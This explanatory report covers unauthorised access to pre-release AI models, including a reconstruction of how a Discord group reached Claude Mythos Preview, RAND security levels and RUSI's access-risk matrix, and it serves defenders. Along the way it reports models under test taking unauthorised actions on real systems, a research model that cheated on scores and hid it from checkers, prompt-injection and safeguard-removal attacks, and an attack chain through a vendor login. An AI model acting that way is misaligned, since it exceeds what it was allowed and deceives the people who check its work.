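# Unauthorised access to AI models before release: how it happens and how to prevent it

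## Who can use a model before release, and what an intruder can take

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model, usually a large language model, that is among the most capable of its time. Training produces a very large set of numbers called weights, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

Developers rarely launch a model on the day training ends. Staff first test it, adjust it and decide whether it is safe to sell, often with help from outside organisations. During this period the model works and some people use it, but the public cannot. It is called a pre-release model, a term that also covers intermediate saved copies (checkpoints) and limited previews for chosen partners. Unauthorised access is any use or copying of such a model that the developer has not permitted, whether by a stranger who breaks in or by someone with a valid login who does more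 than the developer agreed to.

### From finished training to launch

When a model's training ends, its weights sit on servers in a data centre that the developer owns or rents from a cloud company. The researchers who ran the training can reach the checkpoints, and so can some of the engineers who maintain the machines. If the developer rents, the host's administrators also control the building and much of the equipment the model runs on. Attackers can get in through the host, which is easy to leave off a list of people with access because it has no part in building the model. In October 2026, attackers broke into a cloud provider that hosted research machines for Fireworks, an AI infrastructure company, and from there reached Fireworks' own development machines, as Greig reported in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (2026).

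Over the next weeks, staff train the model further so that it follows instructions and refuses dangerous requests. Contractors may write example answers and grade the model's attempts, sometimes in a vendor environment, which is a computer system that an outside company runs or the developer sets up for that company. Several versions of the model now exist, often including a "helpful-only" version that has had no training to refuse. Developers keep this version to find out what the model could do if its refusals failed.

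Employees also start using the model for their own work. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the research organisation RAND, lists this internal deployment as one of five environments in which a model needs protection, along with training, research, the public programming interface (API) and installations that a separate organisation runs on its own premises. By 2026 the internal users include AI agents (programs in which a model carries out long tasks by itself), which write code and run experiments inside the company. A later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), warns that an internal coding assistant with wide access to the codebase can show staff things they have no permission to see. A model under test can also cause a security incident itself. In July 2026 OpenAI said that its pre-release models had caused one at the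 model-sharing site Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026).

Outside testers also get access to models before release. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) names several independent evaluators, including METR, which measures how well models carry out substantial tasks; Apollo Research, which looks for models that covertly pursue their own goals; and Irregular, which tests models' hacking skills. Government bodies do similar work. The UK's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, some of them after launch, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has voluntary testing agreements with developers.

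Outside evaluators get access for only a short time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that the outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Short access helps security because the accounts are open for less time, but hurts it because everyone is setting them up in a hurry.

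Launch customers usually get access last. These are companies that receive the model early to test it or have a product ready. Each has its own employees and laptops, and perhaps its own contractors, so the developer knows least at this stage about who is using the model. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model open only to chosen partners, was at this stage when outsiders gained access to it in April 2026.

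### Query access, weights and know-how

An intruder anywhere along this path is after one of three things, and they differ most in whether the developer can take them back.

Query access is the ability to send prompts to the model and read its answers. The developer can end it at once by disabling an account or a key. Until then the intruder can use the model, and Charnock and colleagues give the example of a malicious evaluator who uses a helpful-only version for help with a cyberattack. The intruder also keeps any saved answers after losing access, and with enough of them can train another model. This is called distillation, and it transfers some of the original's abilities without access to its weights. In September 2026 three US agencies (the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA) warned that six China-based AI firms had done this on an industrial scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini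 and Grok models, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Campaigns of that kind need a great many answers, so someone with a borrowed login and a few days would probably get much less.

Once a model's weights are stolen, the developer cannot cut off access, because the thief can run the model on other machines, with no monitoring and no account to ban. RAND found that abusing stolen weights requires only computing power and the model's architecture. Running the model had an estimated cost in 2024 of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words), and the thief may be able to infer the architecture from the weights. Training the same model from scratch costs far more. RAND cites reported costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

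The thief can also change the model. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, points out that many safeguards are built into the weights, so whoever has the weights also controls those safeguards. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe how easily people remove safeguards from models whose weights are public, for instance by retraining them on harmful examples, and expect stolen weights to carry similar risks. A developer can repair a model on its own servers for all users at once, but it can't repair a copy on someone else's computer.

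Finally, an intruder can take knowledge of how the model was built, including training methods, design choices and ways of preparing data. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues stress how hard this knowledge is to contain. A company can keep the weights, which are a large file, in a few guarded places, but know-how is spread over code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, and some of it can be passed on in a short conversation. Stolen know-how doesn't include a working model, but it lets the thief build better ones, and that advantage may last longer. The researchers give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training a model on people's judgements of its answers. A rival who had obtained this method before its publication could have improved every model it trained from then on.

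Know-how is useful only to someone with the computers, data and engineers to apply it, though a thief without them can sell it to someone who has them. Some of it loses its value within weeks as others discover the same methods. The categories overlap a little, since stolen weights can reveal some of the methods used to make them.

### Why the timing matters

A stolen login to a model is worth much more before release than after. Once the model is on sale, the theft is mostly a billing problem, because the thief could have bought the same access.

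A model taken before release may have unfinished safeguards. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after pre-release tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Anyone who took one of those models during testing would have had a version without the added safeguards. Helpful-only versions are also in use at this stage, and a thief who gets one has no refusals to remove.

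If a model is unusually good at finding software flaws, its developer can warn the software's makers, or let them use the model first, so that they can fix the flaws before attackers have the same tool. A theft during testing also removes that head start. OpenAI's pre-release models caused a real security incident at another company in July 2026, which suggests that the head start is worth protecting.

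An early checkpoint may be weaker than the finished model, and an intruder who can only query the model may lose access within hours. The case for treating pre-release models as more sensitive than released ones is therefore strongest for nearly finished versions of models with dangerous skills, and weaker for a minor update to a product already on the market.

### How deep the access goes

Evaluators and developers classify access by how much of the model's inner workings a person can see or change. Charnock and colleagues use three levels of access.

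- **Black-box access** lets a person query the model and read what comes out. An evaluator who sends it a thousand questions about chemistry and scores the answers has black-box access.
- **Grey-box access** adds a limited view of the inside, or limited power to alter it. An evaluator might see the probability that the model gave to each word it chose, or train the model further on data of their own.
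- **White-box access** opens the model's internal state in full. An evaluator can read and change the activations (the numbers that pass through the model while it works on an answer), for example to check whether it represents a statement as a lie.

Deeper access allows better tests but also leaks more information about the model. A grey-box user may be able to work out the model's size and parts of its design from word probabilities alone. White-box access carries the largest risk because it makes pieces of the model easier to reconstruct.

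"Black-box" describes what a user can see and indicates little about how dangerous the model is. Charnock and colleagues count access to a helpful-only version with its safety filters off as black-box, so long as the user sees only the outputs. "White-box" has no fixed meaning. For Charnock and colleagues, white-box access can run through an API while the weights stay on the developer's servers, whereas Hurel and colleagues define it as full access to weights, architecture, training data and development documents. An agreement that grants an evaluator "white-box access" without defining it therefore leaves unclear whether the weights will leave the developer's servers.

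### Logins, permissions and the way out

Four ideas from ordinary computer security recur in everything that follows.

Authentication checks who someone is, with a password, a security key or both, and authorisation checks what that person may use. An evaluator who signs in with the right password has passed authentication, but if authorisation fails, they can use a different, unannounced model just by typing its name, without stealing anything.

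Least privilege means giving each person or program only the access its task requires. RAND includes it in the lowest of its security levels, as something any organisation should do. For outside testers, Charnock and colleagues point to temporary accounts, used in other industries, that expire automatically when the work is over.

Egress, or data leaving a network, matters for weights because they are so big. In 2024, RAND put the weights of leading models at terabytes and expected them to grow. Sending out one terabyte at one megabyte per second takes more than eleven days, which gives someone time to notice. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) starts from the observation that a weight thief must move far more data out of the data centre than someone who steals customer records. As its title suggests, compression can reduce that amount. An insider who can plug in a USB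 drive can take the weights without using the network.

### RAND's attackers and security levels

How much protection a model needs depends on who is trying to get access to it. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, information security and AI companies, and defined five classes of attack by "operational capacity" (OC), each with a matching security level (SL). The table gives the 2024 definitions, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reused unchanged.

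| Class | Who | Rough effort behind one operation | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1: likely to stop them |
| OC2 | Professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2: likely to stop most |
| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with less money but real access | SL3: likely to stop them |
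| OC4 | Leading state-backed groups, in routine operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, with state help | SL4: likely to stop most |
| OC5 | The most capable states, on their top priorities | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | SL5: "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most |

The wording is more tentative at the bottom of the table because RAND's experts largely agreed about what the first three classes can do but disagreed much more about states. *AI Security Priorities* calls protecting weights against the strongest attackers one of the hardest problems in AI security.

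The step from SL2 to SL3 matters most for a pre-release model, because nearly everyone with access to a model before launch is an insider of some kind. SL2 does not cover insider threats, although RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. Bengio and colleagues report that some developers have publicly committed to protecting weights against insiders and cybercrime syndicates, while others have made no public commitment on security.

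The scale rates only the protection of model weights. RAND excluded misuse of legitimate APIs, so a developer could reach SL4 and an unauthorised person could still query its unreleased model through a customer's account.

### Has anyone stolen a frontier model?

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. News coverage from autumn 2026 does not appear to contain a confirmed case either, but it is weaker evidence than an expert review, and the question is not settled. It can be hard to tell from outside whether weights were taken. In the Fireworks breaches, Greig writes, the intruders took datasets and "other AI-related data", which may or may not include weights.

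RAND's 2024 report counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time was "irreversibly leaked", and cites press reports about Meta and the French developer Mistral. This is consistent with the finding if leaks are counted separately from thefts. By public accounts, both models got out through people to whom the developer had given a copy, without a break-in. Developers who share weights with a partner therefore risk the same kind of leak.

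The lack of publicly known thefts does not show that none has happened. Many of the national security experts RAND spoke to said that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, and RAND notes that most intrusions by such groups run for years before anyone discovers them. The lack of public cases is probably better evidence that criminals haven't stolen a model than that states haven't, because criminals often want to sell or publish what they take, while states have strong reasons to keep a theft secret.

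## How outsiders reached Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026

The best-documented case of unauthorised access to a pre-release model involved query access, with no reported theft of weights. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It offered the model only to partners in Project Glasswing, a programme meant to give defenders a head start. Members of a private Discord channel reportedly used the model from the day it was announced. Bloomberg made the access public on 21 April in *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026).

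Almost everything the public knows about how the group got in comes from one anonymous person. Screenshots and a live demonstration supported that person's account, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026). It is therefore fairly certain that the group could use the model, but much less certain how it gained access. The technology site Slashdot reproduced the main passages of Bloomberg's report under the same title, and their wording suggests that the anonymous person was also the contractor whose access the group used. Such a person would know the details first-hand but would also have reasons to make the incident sound harmless.

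### The draft post that revealed the model

Twelve days before the announcement, Anthropic accidentally revealed the model's name. It stored its website files in a content management system that made every upload public unless someone marked it private, and staff had apparently forgotten to mark some of them. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat*, reported that anyone who knew how to query the system could retrieve close to 3,000 unpublished files without logging in.

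One of the files was a draft announcement of Claude Mythos. As Nolan reported in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (2026), the draft described the model as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". After Fortune contacted Anthropic on 26 March, the company closed the files to the public and blamed human error in the system's settings. It said the drafts did not involve its core infrastructure or AI systems. It also confirmed that early-access customers were testing a new model.

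From then on, anyone looking for unreleased models could find out this one's name and that people outside Anthropic could use it. According to Bloomberg's source, the Discord group was looking for such models, using bots to search unsecured websites for details developers had left there. No account says that the group found the drafts itself or that the drafts revealed where the model ran, so the group may have learned only the model's name from the exposure.

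### The Mercor breach

Mercor is a startup that recruits experts in fields such as medicine and law to produce training data for AI developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Its breach began with LiteLLM, a free software library that connects applications to AI services. According to TechInformed, attackers who had taken over a maintainer's account published two malicious versions of the library on 24 March. These versions collected login credentials from the machines that installed them. Developers download LiteLLM millions of times a day, so the malicious code could spread widely even though it was gone within hours, according to Nolan (2026) in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*.

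Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) says the intruder had access to some of its systems between 24 and 30 March and downloaded data. Someone using the name of the extortion gang Lapsus$ then offered for sale what they said was Mercor's data, including almost a terabyte of source code. A Wired report, reposted by AI News as *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After Data Breach* (2026), quotes a security analyst who saw nothing connecting the offer to the original gang. Investigators linked the LiteLLM attack to a different group, TeamPCP.

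The early worry was that the stolen data would reveal developers' know-how. Meta paused its work with Mercor and later ended it, according to Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*, while OpenAI continued its projects and investigated. The detail that mattered for Mythos was much smaller: the format Anthropic used for its models' online locations, which the stolen data showed, according to Bloomberg's source.

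Neither company has confirmed this. In its final account of the breach, in June, Mercor (2026) did not mention naming details. It said the effect on customers' information was "very limited" because many customers work on their own platforms. That doesn't contradict the source, since even a very limited leak could include a naming format, which can fit in one line of text.

Anthropic knew about the breach before it announced Mythos. Mercor told its staff on 31 March, and by 4 April Anthropic was investigating, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). Anthropic had at least a few days to change how it named unreleased models. It is not publicly known whether the company had worked out by then that the naming format was among the stolen data.

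### A valid login and a good guess

The group also needed an account that Anthropic's systems would accept. Bloomberg's source had done contract work for a company and, through that company, had permission to use Anthropic models and software for evaluating them. Bloomberg withheld the company's name for security reasons. It is unclear whether the contract was still active in April or had ended while the permission remained.

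Once the group had a working account, it found Mythos by making what the source called an educated guess at its location. Developers tend to name their models and addresses in a regular way, so someone who has seen several can often predict the next.

A correct guess should not have worked without authorisation, and Anthropic has not explained why it did. The system may have checked only that the account was valid. Or the contractor may have had permission to use unreleased models in general, as an evaluator might, which would have included Mythos as soon as it was available. The source claimed that the group could also use "a slew of other unreleased Anthropic AI models". Nobody has confirmed this, but if it is true, the weakness was broader than a single rushed mistake on launch day.

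### Where the accounts differ

Retellings of the case disagree about the date. Schappert (2026), in *Mythos access by Discord group reveals real danger of AI-powered hacking*, puts the access in February, and Breached.company's *Mythos Inside* (2026) gives 10 April. Both give the wrong date for the announcement of Project Glasswing. Anthropic announced it on Tuesday 7 April, according to Reuters (2026) and Bloomberg's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026), which was published the next day.

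The reports also disagree about whose login was used, which matters more to a defender. In the passages from Bloomberg's report, the contractor had their own permission. SiliconANGLE and The Decoder write that the group used a member's credentials, which could mean that other people logged in as the contractor. Tom's Hardware says the contractor got in and then gave colleagues access to the model. Hackread's *Discord-Linked Group Accessed Anthropic’s Claude Mythos AI in Vendor Breach* (2026) adds shared accounts and API keys belonging to penetration testing companies, which try to break into clients' systems with their permission.

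If only the contractor used a permission that was too broad, a narrower one would have been enough to prevent the access. If several people used one login, Anthropic or the vendor also needed a way to tie that login to a person. The passages that Slashdot reproduced don't mention shared accounts or penetration testers, so the contractor's own permission is the best-supported explanation. It remains unclear how the other members gained access to the model.

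Later reports also describe the guess differently. Bloomberg wrote that the group guessed the model's "online location". The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) called this a web address. A security executive quoted in eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos* said that the group had reportedly got in "by just changing a model name". These may all describe the same act.

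System Report's *Discord sleuths breach Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026) is best ignored. It claims that the group saw the model's architecture and training data and that Anthropic disabled the accounts within hours. No other source supports either claim, and the second conflicts with Bloomberg's report that the group used the model regularly over two weeks.

### What the group did, and what Anthropic has said

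The group said it wanted to play with new models. Bloomberg's source said that members gave Mythos tasks such as building simple websites and sent it no prompts about cybersecurity, hoping Anthropic would not notice them. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that they still had access when Bloomberg published its story. Anthropic could presumably check the group's claims about its prompts against its logs, but it has not published anything from them.

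Anthropic confirmed less than many headlines implied. It said it was investigating "a report claiming unauthorized access" through one of its vendor environments. The outside companies that use these environments help develop models, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model* (2026). Anthropic also said it had no evidence that the activity had gone beyond the vendor environment or affected its own systems. It did not confirm how long the group had access, the contractor's role or any connection with Mercor.

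Anthropic's statement about its own systems is reassuring about the weights, but the company made it on the day of Bloomberg's report, when the inquiry was probably at an early stage. The statement is little help in assessing query access, which outsiders could have had for two weeks without affecting anything else at Anthropic.

No outcome of the inquiry appears to be public as of early December 2026. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), from 31 August, covers other incidents, in which Claude models under test took unauthorised actions on real computer systems. Three of those incidents also involved an outside company's environment, where a misconfiguration let the models reach the internet. Anthropic continued to add partners after the April case. In June it gave access to another 150 organisations, for a total of about 200, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic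 Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026).

### An ordinary vendor failure or a warning

Much of the reaction focused on how embarrassing the breach was for Anthropic. The company had called the model too dangerous for general release, and this was its third reported lapse in a month. It had also leaked the source code of its coding tool after the draft post leaked and before the Discord group gained access, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code* (2026). Tech Brew (2026) noted that the US cybersecurity agency CISA reportedly had no access to Mythos at the time. Tim Mackey of the software security firm Black Duck told SiliconANGLE that Anthropic's marketing had been "effectively a challenge" to people who like breaking into things.

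Some security specialists see the incident as a familiar vendor problem. IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) stresses that the group used ordinary, well-known techniques. According to The Next Web, the group exploited a gap between Anthropic's controls on its own systems and those of a vendor. Ram Varadarajan, who runs the security company Acalvio, said it took only "a contractor, a URL pattern and a Day-One guess". In this view, a company gave a contractor too much access, as companies often do, and some hobbyists built websites with a model they were not authorised to use.

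Futurism raised the possibility that less scrupulous people had already got in without Anthropic's knowledge. David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access, so a leak "was bound to happen". He added that if a random Discord forum could get in, China already had.

That last step doesn't follow, because the forum had a member with valid permission and a foreign intelligence service would have needed something equivalent. It would not have needed a willing contractor, though, since a stolen vendor login might have worked as well. In the two weeks before the launch, the malicious LiteLLM code was collecting credentials from companies across the industry, but there is no public evidence that anyone used a stolen vendor login to reach Mythos.

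It is also unclear whether Anthropic would have caught someone more dangerous. The group deliberately avoided the prompts most likely to attract attention. An attacker who wanted the model for its hacking skills would have had to send such prompts, which might have alerted Anthropic. But evaluators test those same skills, so the attacker's prompts might have looked normal coming from an evaluator's account.

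On present evidence, the group did little harm and needed little effort. Its money and skill place it near the bottom of RAND's scale, with the amateurs, but it succeeded through an insider's access, which is beyond what SL2 covers. The case is therefore good evidence that someone with a vendor login and worse intentions could have used Mythos in April, though it is weak evidence that anyone did.

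### What would have broken each link

Private drafts and unpredictable model names would have slowed the search, but people determined to find a model may learn its name some other way. Checking which models each account was allowed to use would have helped much more, because it would have stopped the group even with the right name and a valid login.

| Link | Evidence for it | Control that would have broken it |
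|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's website system showed unpublished drafts to anyone | Anthropic confirmed it | Make uploads private by default and require a login for drafts |
| Mercor installed a malicious version of LiteLLM | Mercor confirmed it | Wait a few days before installing new versions of outside software; this one was gone within hours |
| Mercor's stolen data showed how Anthropic named its models | Bloomberg's source only | Keep such details out of vendors' files, and change the naming format after a vendor's breach |
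| A contractor's permission reached further than the contractor's work | Bloomberg's source, in part; the limits of the permission are not public | Limit the permission to the models a task needs, and end it when the task ends |
| Mythos answered an account that had no business using it | Bloomberg saw a demonstration; the cause is not public | Set model entitlements for each account, and have the server check them at every request |
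| Other members of the group used the model | Bloomberg's source; accounts differ on how | Tie each login to one person and one registered device |
| The group kept using the model for two weeks | Bloomberg, from its source and documents | Raise an alert when a vendor's account calls a model outside its assigned work |

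## Listing and ranking the ways in

The controls that would have stopped the Discord group may not be the ones another developer needs most. To identify the developer's own priorities, its security team writes a threat model, which describes what an attacker could take, who might try, how they could do it and which possibilities matter most. For a single pre-release model, the team lists every copy and the routes to each one, then ranks the routes.

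A way in that is left off the list gets no protection. In February 2026 Anthropic published a long assessment of the risks from its models that left out the platforms where contractors rate and test them. About 50,000 people had access to those platforms, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting meant for internal use switched off the platforms' filters for blocking help with biological weapons and kept flagged conversations out of any review. Anthropic later searched the conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse, but in August it raised its estimate of the February risk from "very low" to "low".

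The same platforms were probably the way in to Mythos Preview. Anthropic's August report describes a few contractors at data-labelling companies who exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and then used models outside their assigned work. They had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks, until an outside tip in April. The Next Web does not connect this with the Discord group, but the month, the model and the length of access all match. If it is the same incident, this account is the closest Anthropic has come to publishing a finding from its inquiry. The group would then have needed a flaw in the platform as well as a contractor's login, which changes the likely explanation.

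### Every copy of the model

A model's name usually covers several versions, and each is a separate item for the inventory. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) lists several snapshots with full safety training, several helpful-only snapshots and the release candidate, the version the company means to launch.

Some versions of a model never go on sale. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay about companies' internal models, describes versions with extra training in a dangerous skill such as hacking or biology. Developers make some of these for vetted specialists, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.4 Cyber, and others to test how dangerous a model could become if someone else retrained it.

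Researchers also train "model organisms", copies made to misbehave so that researchers can study the misbehaviour. The commentator thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes one that Anthropic made from an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4.8. It cheated to get high scores, and often tried to hide this if researchers told it they would check. A thief would probably have little use for such a model, but a colleague who mistook it for the ordinary version could do damage with it.

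The most valuable target may be a model that the company built for its own work. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic has an internal model, known only as Model 2, that appears to be stronger than Mythos and that it does not plan to release. Because no launch is planned, a stolen login would stay valuable for as long as Model 2 is stronger than the models people can buy, and the model needs protection for all of that time.

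An inventory also has to list each place where a model runs and the filters used there. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, points out that Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have identical weights. Fable 5 runs behind broader filters, while Mythos 5 is open only to invited partners. Someone stealing the weights would get the same model from either deployment, but someone with a borrowed login would much prefer Mythos 5. Some models also run on other companies' machines. According to Anthropic, the Claude models that broke into real systems during tests were running in an outside evaluator's environment without their cyber safeguards.

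An appendix to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) is one of the few public inventories. It sorts the company's models into eight categories and notes who uses each one, how capable it is and what the company knows about its behaviour. For a threat model, a security team would need one row per copy, showing where the weights are stored, which accounts can query it, which filters are in force and when each outsider's access ends. Companies are unlikely to publish that version because it would be very useful to an attacker.

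### Why some copies escape testing

Companies test models mainly to decide whether to release them, so a model that nobody plans to release may never get a full evaluation. *Closing the AI Security Gap* gives the example of a modified public model that a small team uses for safety research. Anthropic's February inventory lists alignment as "Not evaluated" for models that the company or its customers had fine-tuned, and for small models used for tasks such as screening for misuse. These models were weaker than the main products, so the lack of evaluation was probably harmless.

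It is harder to dismiss for Model 2, which had not been through the full set of pre-release tests when Anthropic described it in August. Anthropic reviews a model before staff start using it, but that review is much shorter than the one before a public release and relies mostly on evidence from older checkpoints, as thezvi notes. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney and Maheshwari, 2026) reports that companies then use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months. For part of that time, the security team may be guarding a model whose abilities nobody has measured properly.

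Outsiders can't easily check any of this. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) finds no standard procedure for reporting on internally deployed models, so a partner or regulator shouldn't assume that a variant missing from the documents doesn't exist.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes an automatic first check on every internal model. The check would cover what the model can do, which company systems it can reach, how it differs from the version it came from and what a thief could do with it. Models that looked worrying would then get a full evaluation. This seems to take less work than fully evaluating every model, but it depends on researchers registering their experimental copies.

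### Stronger protection for riskier copies

The essay's main proposal is "differential security". A company would identify the internal models that pose more risk than its best public one and protect them better by default. At a minimum, this protection would stop routine operations by leading state-backed groups, roughly RAND's SL4.

The essay puts the industry's current protection at about SL3. That may be too high, because SL3 is supposed to stop insiders, and in February Anthropic excluded from its threat model any insider who had, or could request, access to systems that process the weights.

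The proposal is attractive because it covers only a few models, so a company could try stricter security on a small scale before extending it. OpenAI has accepted part of the idea in its safety policy, which requires extra safeguards during development for models that reach, or that it expects to reach, a "Critical" level of capability, whether or not it releases them. That rule would miss untested models and models that are riskier than the flagship but still below Critical. The essay concedes that stricter security burdens the staff who must work under it, and recommends asking them what they could tolerate.

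The benefit of differential security depends on the copy. Model 2 has abilities that Anthropic's public models lack, so guarding its weights more closely would keep those abilities from a thief. There is little point in guarding a helpful-only version's weights better than the flagship's, because anyone who steals the flagship's weights can remove the refusals themselves. The same goes for Mythos 5, which shares its weights with Fable 5. Both need stricter control over who can send them prompts.

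### Seven risks from outside access

After listing the copies, the team asks how someone could reach each one. For weights, Anthropic uses a list of six kinds of attack: compromised staff devices, tampering with suppliers' software or hardware, physical break-ins, compromised cloud systems, gaining higher permissions than an account should have, and moving data out.

Access by people who have permission to use the model needs its own list of risks. The most developed list for evaluators comes from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. RUSI held three online workshops between October and December 2025 with AI engineers, evaluators, security specialists and policy experts, some of them from frontier developers. Participants commented on drafts between sessions, and they and other specialists reviewed the paper early in 2026. In all, 39 experts contributed,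 including those consulted individually. Hurel and colleagues sorted the risks into seven categories.

| Risk | What happens | RUSI's example |
|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Someone gets a working copy, by taking the weights or by distillation | OpenAI's statement that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have distilled its models |
| Capability reconstruction | Someone learns enough about how a model was made to build a similar one | US charges against a former Google employee over secrets of its AI data centres |
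| Model manipulation | Someone alters the model itself, for instance by poisoning its training data | WormGPT, a criminal chatbot whose maker claimed to have retrained an open model |
| Jailbreak or safety bypass | Someone gets an unaltered model to ignore its safety controls | EchoLeak, a flaw that let an email with hidden instructions extract private data from Microsoft's Copilot |
| Accidental exposure | Someone reveals the model, or information about it, by mistake | The leak of Meta's LLaMA after the company shared it with researchers |
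| Credential compromise | Someone obtains an authorised user's login or key | The theft of access tokens from Drift, a sales chatbot |
| Access persistence | Access continues after the authorised period and someone exploits it | A contractor's unprotected folder of guidance for training Anthropic's AI |

RUSI treats weaponisation, the use of a model to cause real harm, separately, as a possible result of the others. Unlike a jailbreak, which ends with the session, manipulation alters the model for everyone who uses it afterwards.

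The examples show that incidents of these kinds happen, but not that they happen through evaluators, and Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that the examples are not specific to third-party testing. The last example fits its category badly because the contractor had left a folder open, and there was no expired permission to exploit.

### How much each kind of access helps an attacker

The workshops also produced a matrix that sets these risks against eight kinds of access, from sending prompts to working on the machines that run the model. "High" means the access is a main mechanism for the attack, which would be significantly harder without it. "Medium" means it helps meaningfully, and "low" means it contributes little or only indirectly. A dash means RUSI considered the combination not applicable. Four rows show most of the pattern.

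| Access | Model theft | Manipulation | Jailbreak | Credential compromise | Access persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending prompts | Medium | – | High | Medium | Medium |
| Reading the model's internals | High | – | Medium | Medium | – |
| Changing the model's internals | Medium | High | High | Medium | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Medium | Low | High | High |

Sending prompts gets a medium rating for theft because it allows distillation. Reading the model's internals gets a high rating because it can include reading the weights. Someone who can change the weights can poison the model, plant a backdoor or remove its safety controls, and Hurel and colleagues consider this the riskiest kind of access overall. Changing the weights gets only a medium rating for theft, presumably because an evaluator can retrain a model through an API without having a copy of the weights.

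These ratings measure how much the access contributes to an attack, not how likely the attack is or how much damage it would do. A security team could easily misread them as a ranking. For example, jailbreaks by people who can send prompts rate high, but evaluators attempt them every day as part of their job.

The ratings are also expert opinion. RUSI calls them "indicative rather than conclusive" and says they may change with the context. Some of the threats are hypothetical, and Hurel and colleagues say it is difficult to tell which. They considered only evaluation companies and independent researchers, so a lab has to do its own rating of access through government testers, staff, cloud hosts and data-labelling contractors.

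Google supported the project. Developers have some incentive to portray outside access as dangerous, but the paper argues for making such access workable, so there is no clear sign that the funding biased the ratings.

### Stolen logins and forgotten accounts

A stolen login gives the thief whatever access its owner had. Being able to send prompts is enough to attempt distillation or jailbreaks, and a login with more access may also let the thief change the weights. People who were never given access can therefore pose every other risk on RUSI's list by compromising credentials.

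One stolen credential can also lead to others. In the Drift case, which Google's security researchers reported in August 2025, thieves used the chatbot's tokens to take large volumes of customer data from companies that used Salesforce. Drift's owner said the thieves were looking for more passwords and access keys. At an AI developer, a thief might start with an evaluator's email account and end up with a key to the model.

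If an account stays open after it is no longer needed, an attacker can keep using it to collect the model's answers for distillation until somebody notices. Often nobody is well placed to notice, because the evaluator has moved on to other work and the developer's staff may assume that the account is still in use for a good reason.

Hurel and colleagues conclude that both problems amplify threats across every type of access. Their matrix doesn't quite match this conclusion, because it treats persistence as not applicable to reading a model's internals or to training data. But an evaluator who could still read the weights a month after the contract ended could also copy them. A team that uses the matrix should probably fill in those entries.

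### Ranking the routes at a fictional lab

Suppose a fictional lab, Larkfield, is three months from launching a model that is good at finding software flaws. Twelve people at an outside evaluator query a helpful-only version through an API. A cloud company hosts the weights of every version. Three thousand contractors from several vendors use a web portal to rate answers from the release candidate, which has its safety filters on.

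Larkfield judges each route by the skill it requires, the chance that a given attacker succeeds before launch, the harm that would follow and whether the lab could undo it. One point of harm represents a hobbyist playing with the release candidate for two weeks. The harm score also reflects whether the harm can be undone, so stolen weights, which Larkfield could never recover, get 1,000 points. Each route's score is its chance of success multiplied by its harm. The numbers here are invented, and a real team's would be rough guesses too.

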